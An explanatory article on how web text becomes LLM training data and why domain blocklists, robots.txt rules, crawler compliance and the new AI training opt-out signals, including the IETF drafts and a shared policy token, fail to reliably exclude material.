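# Why coarse exclusion lists fail to keep material out of AI training data

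## How web text becomes training data, and where material can be kept out

A large language model is a program that learns to continue text, and its training data is the text it learns from. Developers measure this text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and recent models learn from ten trillion or more. Much of the text comes from the web. Programs fetch the pages, clean them up and discard most of them, and nobody reads the text before a model trains on it.

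Developers want to exclude some web text for largely unrelated reasons. Some publishers and authors refuse AI training on their work, and European law lets them opt out. Personal data can resurface in a model's answers. Sexual and illegal material can cause legal trouble and reach people who never asked for it. Practical knowledge about weapons could help someone build one. Test questions have to stay out because if a model has already seen them, its score measures memorization.

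The oldest tools for keeping material out of training data are exclusion lists, which are rules that block text by a simple feature such as its web address, the name of the program that fetched it or a word it contains. They need little computing power, which matters when there are hundreds of billions of pages to filter. They are also coarse, because they go by where a text came from or what it is called, while developers want to exclude text based on what it says. Blocking a newspaper's domain also removes its crossword, but leaves in a forum post that quotes the paper's lead article in full.

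### One page on its way into a model

Suppose a retired virologist keeps a blog and posts practical notes on growing a dangerous virus. A crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically, finds the post. The crawler may belong to an AI developer, or it may be CCBot, which gathers pages for Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives the archive's size as over 300 billion pages, with three to five billion more added each month. The post can be kept out at this stage if the blog's robots.txt file, which lists what named crawlers may fetch, blocks the crawler and the crawler obeys it.

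Developers often disclose little about what happens after that. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 27 open-weight releases (models whose parameters anyone can download) and found that only five adequately described how the developer acquired the data. Reflection AI gives one of the fuller accounts in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes its first open-weight model. The company started with 245 billion raw pages from Common Crawl and unnamed "third-party providers". It extracted the text from each page's HTML and then deleted exact copies, which left 97 billion documents.

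Many pipelines also filter pages by web address, though not always at the same point. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that FineWeb, a public data set that Hugging Face built from Common Crawl, does this at the very start. The pipeline in *CuraWeb* (2026) applies a blacklist of spam and adult domains after removing exact copies, which takes out about 2.3 billion of 41.4 billion documents, or 5.5%. For every page, Reflection recorded whether the domain appears in UT1, a public blocklist sorted by category, and how many blocked words the text contains, as signals for later selection. Lists like these are unlikely to include a site such as a retired virologist's blog.

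Removing near-duplicates (copies that differ slightly) and filtering for quality discard the most text. Reflection sorted its documents into mathematics, code, science and general English, handled other languages separately, and counted what was left after each step.

| Trillions of tokens left | General English | All four groups |
|---|---|---|
| After sorting | 100.8 | 111.0 |
| After removal of near-duplicates | 47.0 | 52.7 |
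| After rule-based quality filters | 14.9 | 19.5 |
| After quality classifiers | 6.7 | 9.7 |

These steps remove more than nine in ten tokens, but none of them checks for forbidden content. The rules measure things like document length, repeated phrases and odd symbols, and the classifiers are small models that score the quality of the text. So whether the virologist's notes survive depends a lot on how he formats them. *Anti-AI in the Wild* ran 2,000 pages of genuine software documentation through two public pipelines. FineWeb's pipeline kept 0.3% of them, though it keeps a third of ordinary Common Crawl pages that pass the language check. The pipeline for C4, an older dataset, kept about half of the documentation. Reflection noticed the same bias. A standard set of rules would have removed 80 to 88% of the technical web text it ended up using, so it separated technical pages early and filtered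 them less strictly. That makes sense for a model built to write code and reason about science, but it probably also keeps some unwanted technical text that the old rules used to delete by accident.

Some pipelines then apply a safety filter. Reflection removed sexual content and scrubbed sensitive personal data, but it leaves filters for individual harms to future models. The virologist's notes would pass because they are neither sexual nor personal. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, Beam answered 61% of questions correctly, the best result among 13 open models in the *Beam Model Technical Report*. The median expert biologist scores below 31%. Other developers do more at this stage. The pipeline in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) includes a classifier for "policy-prohibited data" and an address filter for known malicious domains.

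Reflection checks for test questions separately. It splits each question into overlapping runs of 13 tokens and drops any training document that contains at least 30% of the question's distinct runs. The remaining documents go into the final mixture with source code, scientific papers and scanned documents. Web text, in English and other languages, makes up 40% of Beam's 23.8 trillion training tokens. Much of it is used more than once. Reflection repeats the English pages that its classifier scores highest, up to about twice, which gives extra weight to any well-written page that the filters missed.

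### Inputs that bypass the developer's crawler

None of this required Reflection to have its own crawler. The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content. The summary covers public data sets, private data sets, scraped pages, user data and synthetic data (text that other models wrote), according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, report material in all of these categories. Both companies have their own crawlers, GPTBot and ClaudeBot, and also use Common Crawl, private data from third parties, and the conversations of users whose settings or choices allow it. Anthropic also lists "acquired physical texts", and OpenAI has professionals write examples of their work.

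An exclusion applied at the crawler doesn't cover these other routes unless the developer repeats it there. OpenAI does some of this by also applying refusals addressed to GPTBot to public web data sets, "where those signals are available", and by using a US government list of notorious piracy markets when choosing which sites to drop. But an article pasted into a chat window comes without a web address, and a data set from a broker may also lack one.

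Smaller developers often start from data that someone else has already filtered. About 80% of the pretraining mix in *OPEN-1B* (2026) is web text from public collections. Its developers rely on those collections' filters instead of running them again, so they also inherit whatever the filters missed. *Bielik 11B v3* (2026) describes a strict policy of excluding any source that reserves its rights, and of purging the data from future versions if the reservation comes later. But its developers also use FineWeb and Common Crawl, which other people collected, so they would have to check every web address in those sets to apply the policy fully.

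The summaries are not detailed enough for an outsider to trace any of this. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker from a research group in Dublin, found 80 summaries and 46 models without one. It grades the summaries for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 at D+ for usefulness.

### Recall, precision and leakage

Target documents are the documents a developer wants to remove. Recall is the share of them a measure removes. Precision is the share of removed documents that were targets. Leakage is the target material still in the training set after all the measures have run. If a collection holds 1,000 pages of stolen medical records, and a filter removes 1,200 pages, 900 of them from those records, then recall is 90%, precision is 75%, and 100 pages leak.

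Recall is hard to measure because the missed documents are the ones nobody flagged. Rare targets make it harder. If one document in 100,000 is a target, a random sample of 10,000 will usually contain none. Reflection faced this problem when it tested a detector for scanned pages on which its text-recognition model had got stuck repeating itself. Its engineers oversampled suspicious pages, then weighted each page by the inverse of its chance of selection so that the result still described the whole collection. The detector had 92.0% recall and 89.5% precision. The safety section of the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives no such figures for the filters against sexual content and personal data.

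Rarity also lowers precision. Reflection's detector wrongly flagged only 0.06% of clean pages. In a collection of a billion documents containing 10,000 targets, a filter with that error rate and 90% recall would remove 9,000 targets and about 600,000 harmless documents, a precision of 1.5%. To keep more of the harmless documents, a developer has to make the filter less sensitive, which lowers recall.

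The usual answer is to put several filters in a row. If N target documents go in, and three filters have recalls r₁, r₂ and r₃ with independent errors, then

documents left = N × (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)

With 1,000,000 target documents and three filters that each have 90% recall, 1,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1,000 documents remain. This assumes the filters are independent, meaning that a document that gets past one filter is no more likely than any other target to get past the next. If all three filters miss the same documents, the second and third remove nothing more, and 100,000 remain.

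Multiplying the filters' miss rates gives the wrong answer if the filters share even a fairly small blind spot. If 5% of the target documents are in a language none of the filters can handle, errors on the other 95% are independent, and each filter still has 90% recall overall, about 50,100 documents get through. Nearly all of them come from that 5%, and a fourth filter of the same kind would catch only about 130 more.

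Multiplying the rates is valid without any assumption if each rate is measured on the documents that reached that stage. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, replaced the reader comments on web pages with test text and followed the pages through the filters of Dolma 3, an open training set. The general rules passed 28.8% of the pages, the English-language filter 40.4% of what it received, and the quality classifier 47.1% of the rest, so 5.5% passed all three. A developer cannot safely multiply three recalls that were each measured on a fresh sample.

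It is hard to say in general how independent real filters are. A domain blocklist and a classifier at least use different information (the address and the words), while two classifiers trained on the same labelled examples will tend to miss the same documents. *FLUX* (2026) describes the pipelines for Common Crawl as "largely homogeneous" in their core design. If so, running a public data set through a second developer's similar filters may add less than the formula predicts.

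### Five claims about an exclusion

"We excluded this material" can mean at least five things, and they differ a great deal in what it takes to back them up.

1. The named crawler obeyed the site.
2. No document came from the excluded address.
3. No exact or near copy of the material is in the data.
4. No document states the excluded content in any wording.
5. The model has not learned the content.

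A site owner can check in the server logs whether a crawler obeys robots.txt, provided the requests really come from the crawler named in them. *What is Reflectionbot?*, an entry in Known Agents' directory of crawlers, lists Reflection's crawler as one that should follow robots.txt and whose requests a site can authenticate. Even if Reflectionbot complies perfectly, a site owner who has blocked it still doesn't know whether the site is in Beam, because the web sources Reflection names for Beam are outside providers and Common Crawl.

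Claim 2 therefore needs a source record for every document, whoever collected it. Reflection is in a good position here, at least internally, because it fixed the entire sequence of training text before the run began and kept a link from each stretch of tokens to its source document. But even a perfect record would not help the publisher of the pasted article, because the article came from a chat log and it would be true to say that it did not come from the publisher's address.

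To rule out copies (claim 3), the developer has to compare texts, which requires a copy of the excluded material and a decision about how similar is too similar. This should be easiest for test questions, since the developer can usually get the exact wording, but none of the 41 releases that Islam and Zaman examined, including fully open ones, met their criterion for reporting the overlap between training data and tests. The search is also fallible, and Reflection concedes that the method it used on its later training tasks can miss pairs that are similar enough to count.

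Reflection also concedes that this method does not assess meaning, so paraphrases and translations can pass. This gap matters more now that developers reword text on purpose. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes how, for one part of Beam's training, Reflection had models turn community forum threads into standalone questions, varied so that the result is "never a verbatim copy". A search for copies is poorly suited to finding such text. Supporting claim 4 requires judging what every document says, in every language, and measuring the recall of the judge, whether human or machine.

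Claim 5 is about the model, so inspecting the data cannot settle it. A model may work out a fact from several documents even if none of them states it. A document can also be in the data and leave no usable trace in the model, in which case claim 5 is true and claim 4 is false. Testing claim 5 therefore requires questioning the finished model, though a wrong answer may mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that the question was poor.

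## How robots.txt works and which crawlers obey it

The best-known way to refuse an AI crawler is robots.txt, which is much older than language models and had a different purpose. The webmaster Martijn Koster created it in 1994 after crawlers overwhelmed his site, according to Gary Illyes of Google in *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*. Search engines adopted it to help site owners manage server load, and for more than 20 years it was only an informal convention. In 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet, formalized it as RFC 9309, *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues. RFC 9309 states that crawlers "are requested to honor" the rules, which "are not a form of access authorization".

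### How a crawler reads the file

The crawler first requests the file from a fixed address, /robots.txt at the top level of the site. The file is divided into groups, each of which names one or more crawlers and lists the paths they may or may not fetch. The crawler looks for its own name, ignoring capitalization, and if several groups name it, it combines their rules. If no group names it, it follows the group marked with an asterisk. If there is no such group, it may fetch everything.

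Suppose the retired virologist from the previous section wants to keep OpenAI's training crawler off his blog completely. He wants all other crawlers to stay out of his laboratory notes, but he doesn't mind if they read the gardening notes he keeps in the same folder. He could write this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /notes/
Allow: /notes/garden/
```

GPTBot has its own group and may fetch only robots.txt, which is always allowed. No group names Common Crawl's CCBot, so it follows the asterisk group. It may fetch /about, because no rule matches that path, but not /notes/culture.html, which matches the "disallow" rule for /notes/. The page /notes/garden/roses.html matches both rules, so the rule with the longer path applies. The "allow" path has 14 characters and the "disallow" path has 7, so CCBot may fetch the page.

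If the virologist later adds a group for CCBot with a single line about his photographs, the asterisk group no longer applies to CCBot, and it is allowed to crawl his laboratory notes. Anyone can also read the file, so the line about /notes/ shows visitors where to find the folder he wanted to protect. Koster and colleagues warn about this and recommend access controls, such as a password, for anything that needs protection.

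If a crawler asks for robots.txt and gets an error in the 400 range, such as "not found" or "forbidden", it is allowed to fetch anything on the site. If it gets an error in the 500 range, which means the server has failed, it must assume that everything is off limits, at least for a while. So a site that answers every request from a crawler with "forbidden", including the request for robots.txt, gives that crawler no rules to follow.

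A crawler may keep a copy of robots.txt, but it should not rely on that copy for more than 24 hours unless the site is unreachable, so even an obedient crawler can take a day to pick up a new rule. Programs also misread the file. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) used Google's robots.txt parser because custom parsers tend to make mistakes. They estimated that the parser used in an earlier study had an error rate of about 10%.

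### Who gets named, and who does the naming

Nothing enforces any of these steps. A crawler's operator can program it to ignore robots.txt. The operator also chooses the user agent, the name the crawler gives when it requests a page, so the crawler can present itself as an ordinary browser or as another company's crawler. A site can detect a false claim to be another company's crawler if that company publishes the network addresses its crawler uses. Liu and colleagues listed 21 AI crawlers and found published addresses for nine of them.

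To disallow AI crawlers by name, a site owner has to know their names. Known Agents' *Publisher Robots.txt Leaderboard* checks the files of 1,000 leading publishers against every AI scraper in its directory, and the average publisher's rules cover 21% of them. An asterisk group that disallows everything would cover the rest, but it would also disallow any search engine the owner forgot to exempt. Fewer than 2% of the popular sites that Liu and colleagues studied have such a group.

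Site owners also tend to learn crawlers' names late. No site could disallow GPTBot by name before OpenAI announced it in August 2023, and a rule added later has no effect on pages a crawler has already collected.

Liu and colleagues tracked the robots.txt files of 40,455 consistently popular sites from October 2022 to October 2024. By the end, 12 to 14% of the very largest sites and 8 to 10% of the others fully disallowed at least one AI crawler. GPTBot and CCBot were named most often. Between August 2023 and October 2024, however, 484 sites dropped their restrictions on GPTBot, many of them owned by publishers that had signed licensing deals with OpenAI. Another 79 sites explicitly allowed GPTBot, including some shopping sites and popular right-wing misinformation sites. Because the sites that refuse are not a random sample of the web, their refusals skew the training data.

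Large publishers have staff who can edit a robots.txt file, but many individual authors have never heard of it. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists who share their work online, and 59% did not know the term "robots.txt". After reading a short explanation, three quarters of those artists said they would probably use it, although 77% doubted that AI companies would respect it.

Many artists can't edit their robots.txt file directly. The researchers also looked at 1,182 artists' websites and found that more than 78% ran on one of eight hosting services. Only one of these, the paid version of Wix, lets customers edit the file, and none of the artists using it had done so. Squarespace offers a switch, which 49 of its 293 artists had turned on. The switch only adds ten AI user agents to robots.txt, although Squarespace tells customers that "your site won't be scanned to train AI models".

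### Two tests of obedience

Researchers can use server logs to measure how well crawlers obey robots.txt, at least for crawlers that identify themselves truthfully. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) analyzed logs of about 3.9 million requests to 36 websites at Duke, the researchers' own university. The visitors included 130 bots that identified themselves.

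On one of these sites, the researchers used four robots.txt files in turn, each stricter than the last, for two weeks each. The first was permissive and served as a baseline. The second specified a delay between requests, the third allowed crawling of only one part of the site, and the fourth disallowed all crawling.

They measure compliance as the share of a bot's requests that followed the rule. Under the waiting rule, a request counts as compliant if it came long enough after the previous one. Under the third file, it counts if it was for the permitted part of the site. When everything is off limits, the only permitted request is for robots.txt. A bot that requests only that file scores 1.000, while a bot that requests it once and then makes 19 requests for forbidden pages scores 0.05.

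In the first version of the paper, from May 2025, average compliance was 0.618 with the waiting rule, 0.314 with the restriction to one part of the site and 0.261 with the full refusal. Bots complied least with the full refusal, the rule that matters most to an owner who wants to stay out of training data. The figure for the waiting rule probably overstates compliance, since a bot that visits twice a day will satisfy the rule without having read it. RFC 9309 doesn't define a waiting rule, so crawlers can ignore one and still follow the standard.

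The averages combine bots that behaved very differently. Under the full refusal, GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and Amazonbot all scored 1.000, while ByteDance's Bytespider, Apple's Applebot and headless browsers (browsers that programs control without a window) scored below 0.05. Some bots never requested robots.txt, and AI search crawlers were among the groups that rarely did. Kim and colleagues also found requests that used a known crawler's name but came from networks that crawler does not normally use, a sign of false user agents.

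The measure can give a higher score to a bot that takes more forbidden pages. A bot that reads robots.txt 50 times and takes 50 forbidden pages scores 0.5, while one that reads it once and takes four scores 0.2. A bot that stops visiting gets no score. All the results under changing rules come from one university site, where each robots.txt file was up at a different time, so some of the differences between files could come from changes in which bots happened to visit.

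Liu and colleagues ran a simpler test. They built two small websites, one that disallowed all crawlers with an asterisk and one that disallowed every AI crawler on their list by name. They linked to both from their own pages and waited from September 2024 to March 2025. They also checked visitors' network addresses in case a crawler gave a false name. Nine AI crawlers visited unprompted, and seven obeyed robots.txt: Amazonbot, Applebot, CCBot, ClaudeBot, GPTBot, Meta-ExternalAgent and OAI-SearchBot, which indexes pages for ChatGPT's search. Bytespider read the file and ignored it. ChatGPT-User, which opens pages when a ChatGPT user asks about something, visited once and did not read the file.

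Five crawlers appear in both sets of results:

| Crawler | Compliance under full refusal (Kim and colleagues) | Behaviour on the test sites (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | 1.000 | Obeyed |
| ClaudeBot | 1.000 | Obeyed |
| Amazonbot | 1.000 | Obeyed |
| Applebot | Below 0.05 | Obeyed |
| Bytespider | Below 0.05 | Read the file, did not obey |

The studies agree on four of the five crawlers, and their agreement is fairly strong evidence for GPTBot and ClaudeBot because the sites and methods were so different. The disagreement about Applebot may come from how the tests were set up. The rules never changed on the sites that Liu and colleagues built, but they changed every two weeks on the Duke site. A crawler that rarely re-reads robots.txt would look obedient on the unchanging sites, but could spend much of the Duke test following an outdated, looser file. Requests from an impostor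 using Applebot's name would also lower its score if they were counted.

Neither study could test crawlers that never visited. Of the 21 real crawlers on Liu and colleagues' list, 12 never visited unprompted, and for several of those the researchers found no promise to obey robots.txt. Known Agents reports that AI scrapers and data providers follow robots.txt 97.8% of the time, which is consistent with the compliance of the large training crawlers. But that figure covers only bots that someone has identified, and a scraper posing as an ordinary browser is hard to count.

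### Fetchers that act for a user

User-triggered fetchers, the programs that open a page when somebody asks a chatbot about it, obey robots.txt less often. In November 2024, Liu and colleagues asked several assistants to visit their test sites. The built-in fetchers of ChatGPT and Meta's assistant both read robots.txt and stayed out. The researchers also tested 23 third-party crawlers that apps in ChatGPT's store use to read web pages. One obeyed robots.txt, one fetched the file incorrectly because of a bug, one usually skipped it, and the other 20 never requested it.

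On December 9, 2025, OpenAI removed the statement that ChatGPT-User complies with robots.txt from its documentation, according to PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026). OpenAI now says that users initiate ChatGPT-User's visits, so robots.txt rules may not apply. Perplexity says its own fetcher, Perplexity-User, generally ignores the file for the same reason, and Google takes a similar position on Google-Agent, which it added to its list of fetchers in March 2026. Anthropic says that all three of its bots comply with robots.txt, including its fetcher, Claude-User.

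The argument for ignoring robots.txt is that the fetcher does what a browser does. A person who opens a page in Chrome isn't bound by the file, and it's not obvious why asking an assistant to open the page should be different. RFC 9309 defines crawlers as "automated clients", which seems to include fetchers, but its example is a search engine following links from page to page, and Liu and colleagues think the standard doesn't clearly cover visits that a user triggers. Publishers can reply that the person never sees the page or its advertisements. If they have also written a rule for that fetcher by name, there's little doubt about what they wanted.

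TollBit, which monitors bots and licenses content for publishers, counts any request for a disallowed address as a bypass, even if the bot's operator says it has no obligation to obey robots.txt. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that 13.26% of requests from AI bots bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, about four times the earlier share.

*OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot*, in Search Engine Journal, reports TollBit's figures for European sites in the first half of 2026. About 15% of identified AI page fetchers reached addresses that the sites had disallowed. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot each did so on nearly half of the sites that named them. ChatGPT-User reached the most sites, but it is also the fetcher that the most sites disallow. Only 9% of European sites disallow Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America. PPC Land points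 out that a bot can't break a rule if no site names it, so a low count of bypasses may only mean that the bot is obscure.

Visits that users trigger through an AI assistant also matter for training data, though less directly than training crawls. OpenAI says it doesn't train directly on pages its assistant fetches. Liu and colleagues raise the possibility that a page's text could end up in a conversation the company later trains on, but they don't show that it happens. They also saw Meta use the same two user agents for training crawls and user-triggered visits, so a site owner reading the logs couldn't tell them apart.

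Companies sometimes dispute whose bot crawled a site. In August 2025 Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, accused Perplexity of using undeclared names to crawl sites whose owners had refused it access. Cloudflare said it had set up new websites that disallowed all crawlers, and that Perplexity could still answer questions about their content. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots. Perplexity denied the accusation and said Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's. It also argued that fetching a page at a user's request is not crawling. A site owner has little chance of settling such a dispute from the logs, because they don't show who operates a bot that uses an undeclared name.

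### Blocking at the server or network

Site owners who don't want to rely on crawlers obeying robots.txt can have the server refuse to deliver the page. Liu and colleagues measured how common this is by visiting the 10,000 most popular sites with an ordinary browser name and then with two names belonging to Anthropic's crawlers. At least 14% of the sites refused requests made under the Anthropic names. Only 35 of those 1,433 sites also had explicit rules for the two names in robots.txt, so counting robots.txt rules alone misses most of these refusals.

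Many sites leave the blocking to a reverse proxy, a service that receives visitors' requests before they reach the site's own server. Cloudflare, the largest example in Liu and colleagues' study, offers a one-click setting called Block AI Bots. Cloudflare did not publish which bots the setting covered, so the researchers put their own site behind it and sent requests under the AI user-agent names on their list and 590 others. With the setting on, Cloudflare blocked 17 AI user agents but let Applebot and OAI-SearchBot through. Among the popular Cloudflare sites whose settings the researchers could determine, 5.7% had turned it on.

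Blocking is stronger than robots.txt because it doesn't depend on the crawler's cooperation, but the site owner still has to recognize the crawler. Blocking also can't separate two uses of the same visit. Googlebot collects pages for Google's search engine, and a site that blocks it disappears from the search results. To stay in search but refuse AI training, the owner has to add a robots.txt rule for Google-Extended, one of several signals made specifically for AI training. No crawler uses that name when it visits, so the rule depends on Google's cooperation, as the rest of robots.txt does.

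PPC Land describes a policy Cloudflare announced in July 2026 that divides AI bots into search crawlers, training crawlers and agents acting for a user. From September 15, 2026, the default for new domains was to block training crawlers and agents on pages with advertisements and to allow search crawlers. If a crawler combines search with training, the stricter rule applies, so customers who choose to block training will also block Googlebot, Applebot and BingBot. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than 20% of web domains, hopes the policy will push operators to run separate crawlers for separate purposes.

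Blocking AI crawlers can reduce a site's traffic. Researchers at Rutgers and Wharton found that news publishers who blocked them through robots.txt lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks, according to PPC Land. The loss appeared in data on people's browsing, so fewer bot visits don't fully explain it.

### What an obedient crawler proves

If GPTBot reads the virologist's file and never requests another page, his server logs will support only the first of the five claims, that the named crawler obeyed the site. That is still useful, because a small blog that few people copy or link to may reach AI training data mostly through a handful of large crawlers, and both studies indicate that GPTBot and ClaudeBot stay out when told to.

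His notes could still be in OpenAI's training data, because GPTBot may have collected them before he wrote the rule, or another supplier may have passed them on.

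## Opt-out signals made for AI, and what they cover

A robots.txt rule specifies which pages a crawler may fetch. Site owners who object to AI training care more about what a company does with the text afterwards. *Google's Illyes* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google made this distinction in a video on October 22, 2026, saying that robots.txt covers crawling and that how anyone uses the content is a separate matter. Eight days later, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a signal about AI training that goes in robots.txt. It is the newest of several attempts to use the file to state what a company may do with a page.

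### Crawler names and usage switches

The simplest approach is for AI companies to run a separate crawler for each purpose. OpenAI uses OAI-SearchBot for search, so a site can block its training crawler, GPTBot, and still appear in ChatGPT's search results. Anthropic also gives its training crawler a separate name, ClaudeBot, so that sites can block it separately. Site owners need a rule for each company, but they can check their server logs to see whether the crawler stays away.

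Google and Apple each use one main crawler for several purposes, so they offer separate opt-out names that no crawler uses. If a site disallows Applebot-Extended, Applebot still fetches its pages, but Apple promises not to train its models on them. As Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining Google-Extended*, Google-Extended covers both training Gemini models and grounding answers in Gemini Apps and Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for developers. Grounding means giving a model web pages to read while it answers. Disallowing Google-Extended has no effect on Google Search, including its AI Overviews and AI Mode.

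Cloudflare introduced a more general version in September 2025. Its Content Signals are written as a line in robots.txt, such as `Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no`, addressed to every company. Cloudflare added the line to the files it manages for customers, which covered more than 3.8 million domains. It's hard to know how many of the owners thought about these refusals. Lumar's *AIPREF Content-Usage*, a page by a vendor of website-auditing tools, notes that Content Signals are not on track to become an internet standard.

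### The IETF's two drafts

By the end of 2025 there were several competing signals, which Keller (2026) surveys in *Divergent Mechanisms, Elusive Vocabularies*. Sites don't use them consistently. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a tracker by the news industry standards body IPTC that also covers marks embedded in image files, describes the overlap between signals as patchy.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which had already standardized robots.txt, set up a working group called AI Preferences to develop a standard for AI opt-out signals. The group has adopted two drafts, one defining the uses a site can refuse and the other defining how to attach a refusal to a page.

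Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, distinguish three uses:

- **AI training** is "using an asset to modify the learned parameters of a generative AI model".
- **AI use** is giving content to a generative model as input when the user did not supply it directly. Grounding falls under this.
- **Search** is selecting pages and sending people to them, with a link and perhaps an excerpt, but without a generated summary.

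A site can allow or disallow each use. If it does neither, its preference is "unknown", and the draft doesn't specify what a company should do in that case. If two statements conflict, the refusal takes precedence.

An owner who refuses AI training under this definition still permits some uses they might not expect. A developer could use the page to train a quality classifier like those in the first section, because a classifier doesn't generate anything. If the owner allows search, the page can also be used to train models that serve only the search engine, even if the owner has refused AI training. When one model rewrites an article and another trains on the result, the rewriting is AI use, but the definition doesn't settle whether the second step counts as training on the article.

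The attachment draft, Illyes and Thomson (2025), in *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, adds a line called Content-Usage. A server can send it along with each page or put it in robots.txt, and the version of August 2026, Illyes and Thomson's *AI Preference Attachment*, keeps this syntax. Suppose the virologist now lets everyone fetch his whole blog, but wants only the gardening notes in training data:

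```
User-agent: GPTBot
Allow: /

User-agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
Content-Usage: /notes/garden/ train-ai=y
```

Most crawlers would follow the asterisk group, which contains a refusal for everything except the gardening notes, where the rule with the longer path takes precedence. GPTBot has its own group, so it would ignore the asterisk group and find no preference. To cover GPTBot, he would have to repeat the two Content-Usage lines in its group.

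If he went back to disallowing /notes/ outright, his laboratory notes would carry no training preference, because under the attachment draft preferences apply only to pages that a crawler may fetch. A developer who got a copy by another route would find no Content-Usage refusal for it.

Neither draft is finished. The vocabulary draft carries a notice that its contents do not reflect the group's consensus. Alissa Cooper (2026) reports in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that the group is close to agreeing on training and has mostly agreed on search, but is still arguing over AI use. Lumar rated adoption of Content-Usage as "specification only" on October 5, 2026. Google's robots.txt parser also drops any line it doesn't recognize, as Sasson (2026) notes in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, so a new kind of line does nothing until the company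 changes its software.

### The shared signal of October 30, 2026

Kevin Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, gets around this obstacle by adding no new kind of line. Kelley, who works on standards at Anthropic, puts the preference in an ordinary robots.txt group. The user-agent line names a "policy token" where the crawler's name would normally go. The example in the draft is short:

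```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

This refuses AI training on the whole site apart from the press kit.

An asterisk group never applies to the token, and a file without a group for the token states no preference. This makes sense because site owners wrote their asterisk groups with crawling in mind. If those groups counted, a line that lets search engines in would become permission to train on the site. But a site that disallows every crawler with an asterisk has also stated no training preference in the new system. Kelley observed that no existing robots.txt file stated one when he submitted the draft.

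The token governs how a page may be used, but a training crawler that respects it will still request the page. To keep a company from getting the page, a site owner needs a rule for that company's crawler or a block at the server.

The four companies plan to start at different times, and the same three lines will have different effects:

| Company | Start | Effect of a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Work under way, no completion date | Refuses training |
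| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | Refuses training; existing GPTBot rules stay in force |
| Microsoft | February 1, 2027 | Refuses training; grounding has a separate setting |
| Google | Early 2027 | Refuses training, and also grounding in Gemini Apps and Vertex AI unless the site sets Google-Extended separately |

Google will apply the refusal more broadly than the token's name suggests, treating it as if the site had disallowed Google-Extended. That setting can't refuse training while still allowing grounding, which is Gemini's use of web pages to answer questions. A publisher who only wants to stay out of training data will therefore lose grounding too. Phillips (2026) says in *One Signal, Three Decisions* that setting Google-Extended explicitly avoids this, but then the publisher must again manage separate rules for each company.

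Microsoft's new preferences treat training and grounding separately. A site owner can refuse grounding for a page altogether, or allow it in Microsoft's own products, such as Copilot, and refuse it in the services Microsoft sells to other businesses. Many sites use two older tags, NoArchive and NoCache, to limit what Microsoft's AI does with their pages. These tags will stop working for that purpose on March 1, 2027, according to Sasson and to Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*. But once Microsoft finds either new preference anywhere on a site, it will ignore the old tags on all of that site's pages. An owner who converts ten pages out of a thousand as a trial would remove the old protection from the other 990.

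OpenAI hasn't said which rule it follows if a site allows GPTBot but uses the token to refuse training. Sasson advises site owners to keep the two rules consistent.

Accounts differ on whether anyone honours the token yet. Kelley told the working group's mailing list on October 30 that Anthropic had started implementing support, but Rijo wrote the next day that no company had said it was reading the signal. Owen (2026), in *What the new AI scraping opt-out means for your content*, relays a report in The Verge that Anthropic had already adopted it. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, wrote on November 10 that Anthropic was rolling it out. Most likely, Anthropic has it partly working and the others do not. A site owner can't test this, because a crawler that honours the token fetches the same pages as one that ignores it.

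Google has already used the token as a site owner. In *Google blocks 41 AI crawlers from Maps in its own robots.txt*, Rijo (2026) reports that Google's file listed 41 AI crawlers, including GPTBot and ClaudeBot, under the shared opt-out in November to keep them away from Google Maps. Google-Extended was not among them. Google evidently thinks rules for individual crawlers are still needed alongside the token, at least for now.

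### The argument over the shared signal

The companies' main argument is that the token saves work. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* explains that site owners previously had to identify individual crawlers and keep separate rules for every provider. Even leading publishers leave most AI scrapers unnamed in their rules. With the token, site owners don't need to know any crawler's name. The token would also cover crawlers that participating companies launch later, which a list of names can't do.

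Cooper, who runs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, agrees that the draft's key value is that many crawlers could read the token with their existing software. Her first criticism is that it is an individual draft, which has no formal standing. Anyone may submit one, and the IETF receives more than 1,000 a year. The working group has not considered it, whereas participants reached rough consensus to pursue the other two drafts. She expects that this may not matter, because if the largest search and AI companies read the token and site owners start using it, it becomes the standard in practice, whatever the group decides. Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers working on standards, objects to a standard being set that way. He told reporters that backing a draft before the IETF had reviewed it was "the antithesis" of the standards process.

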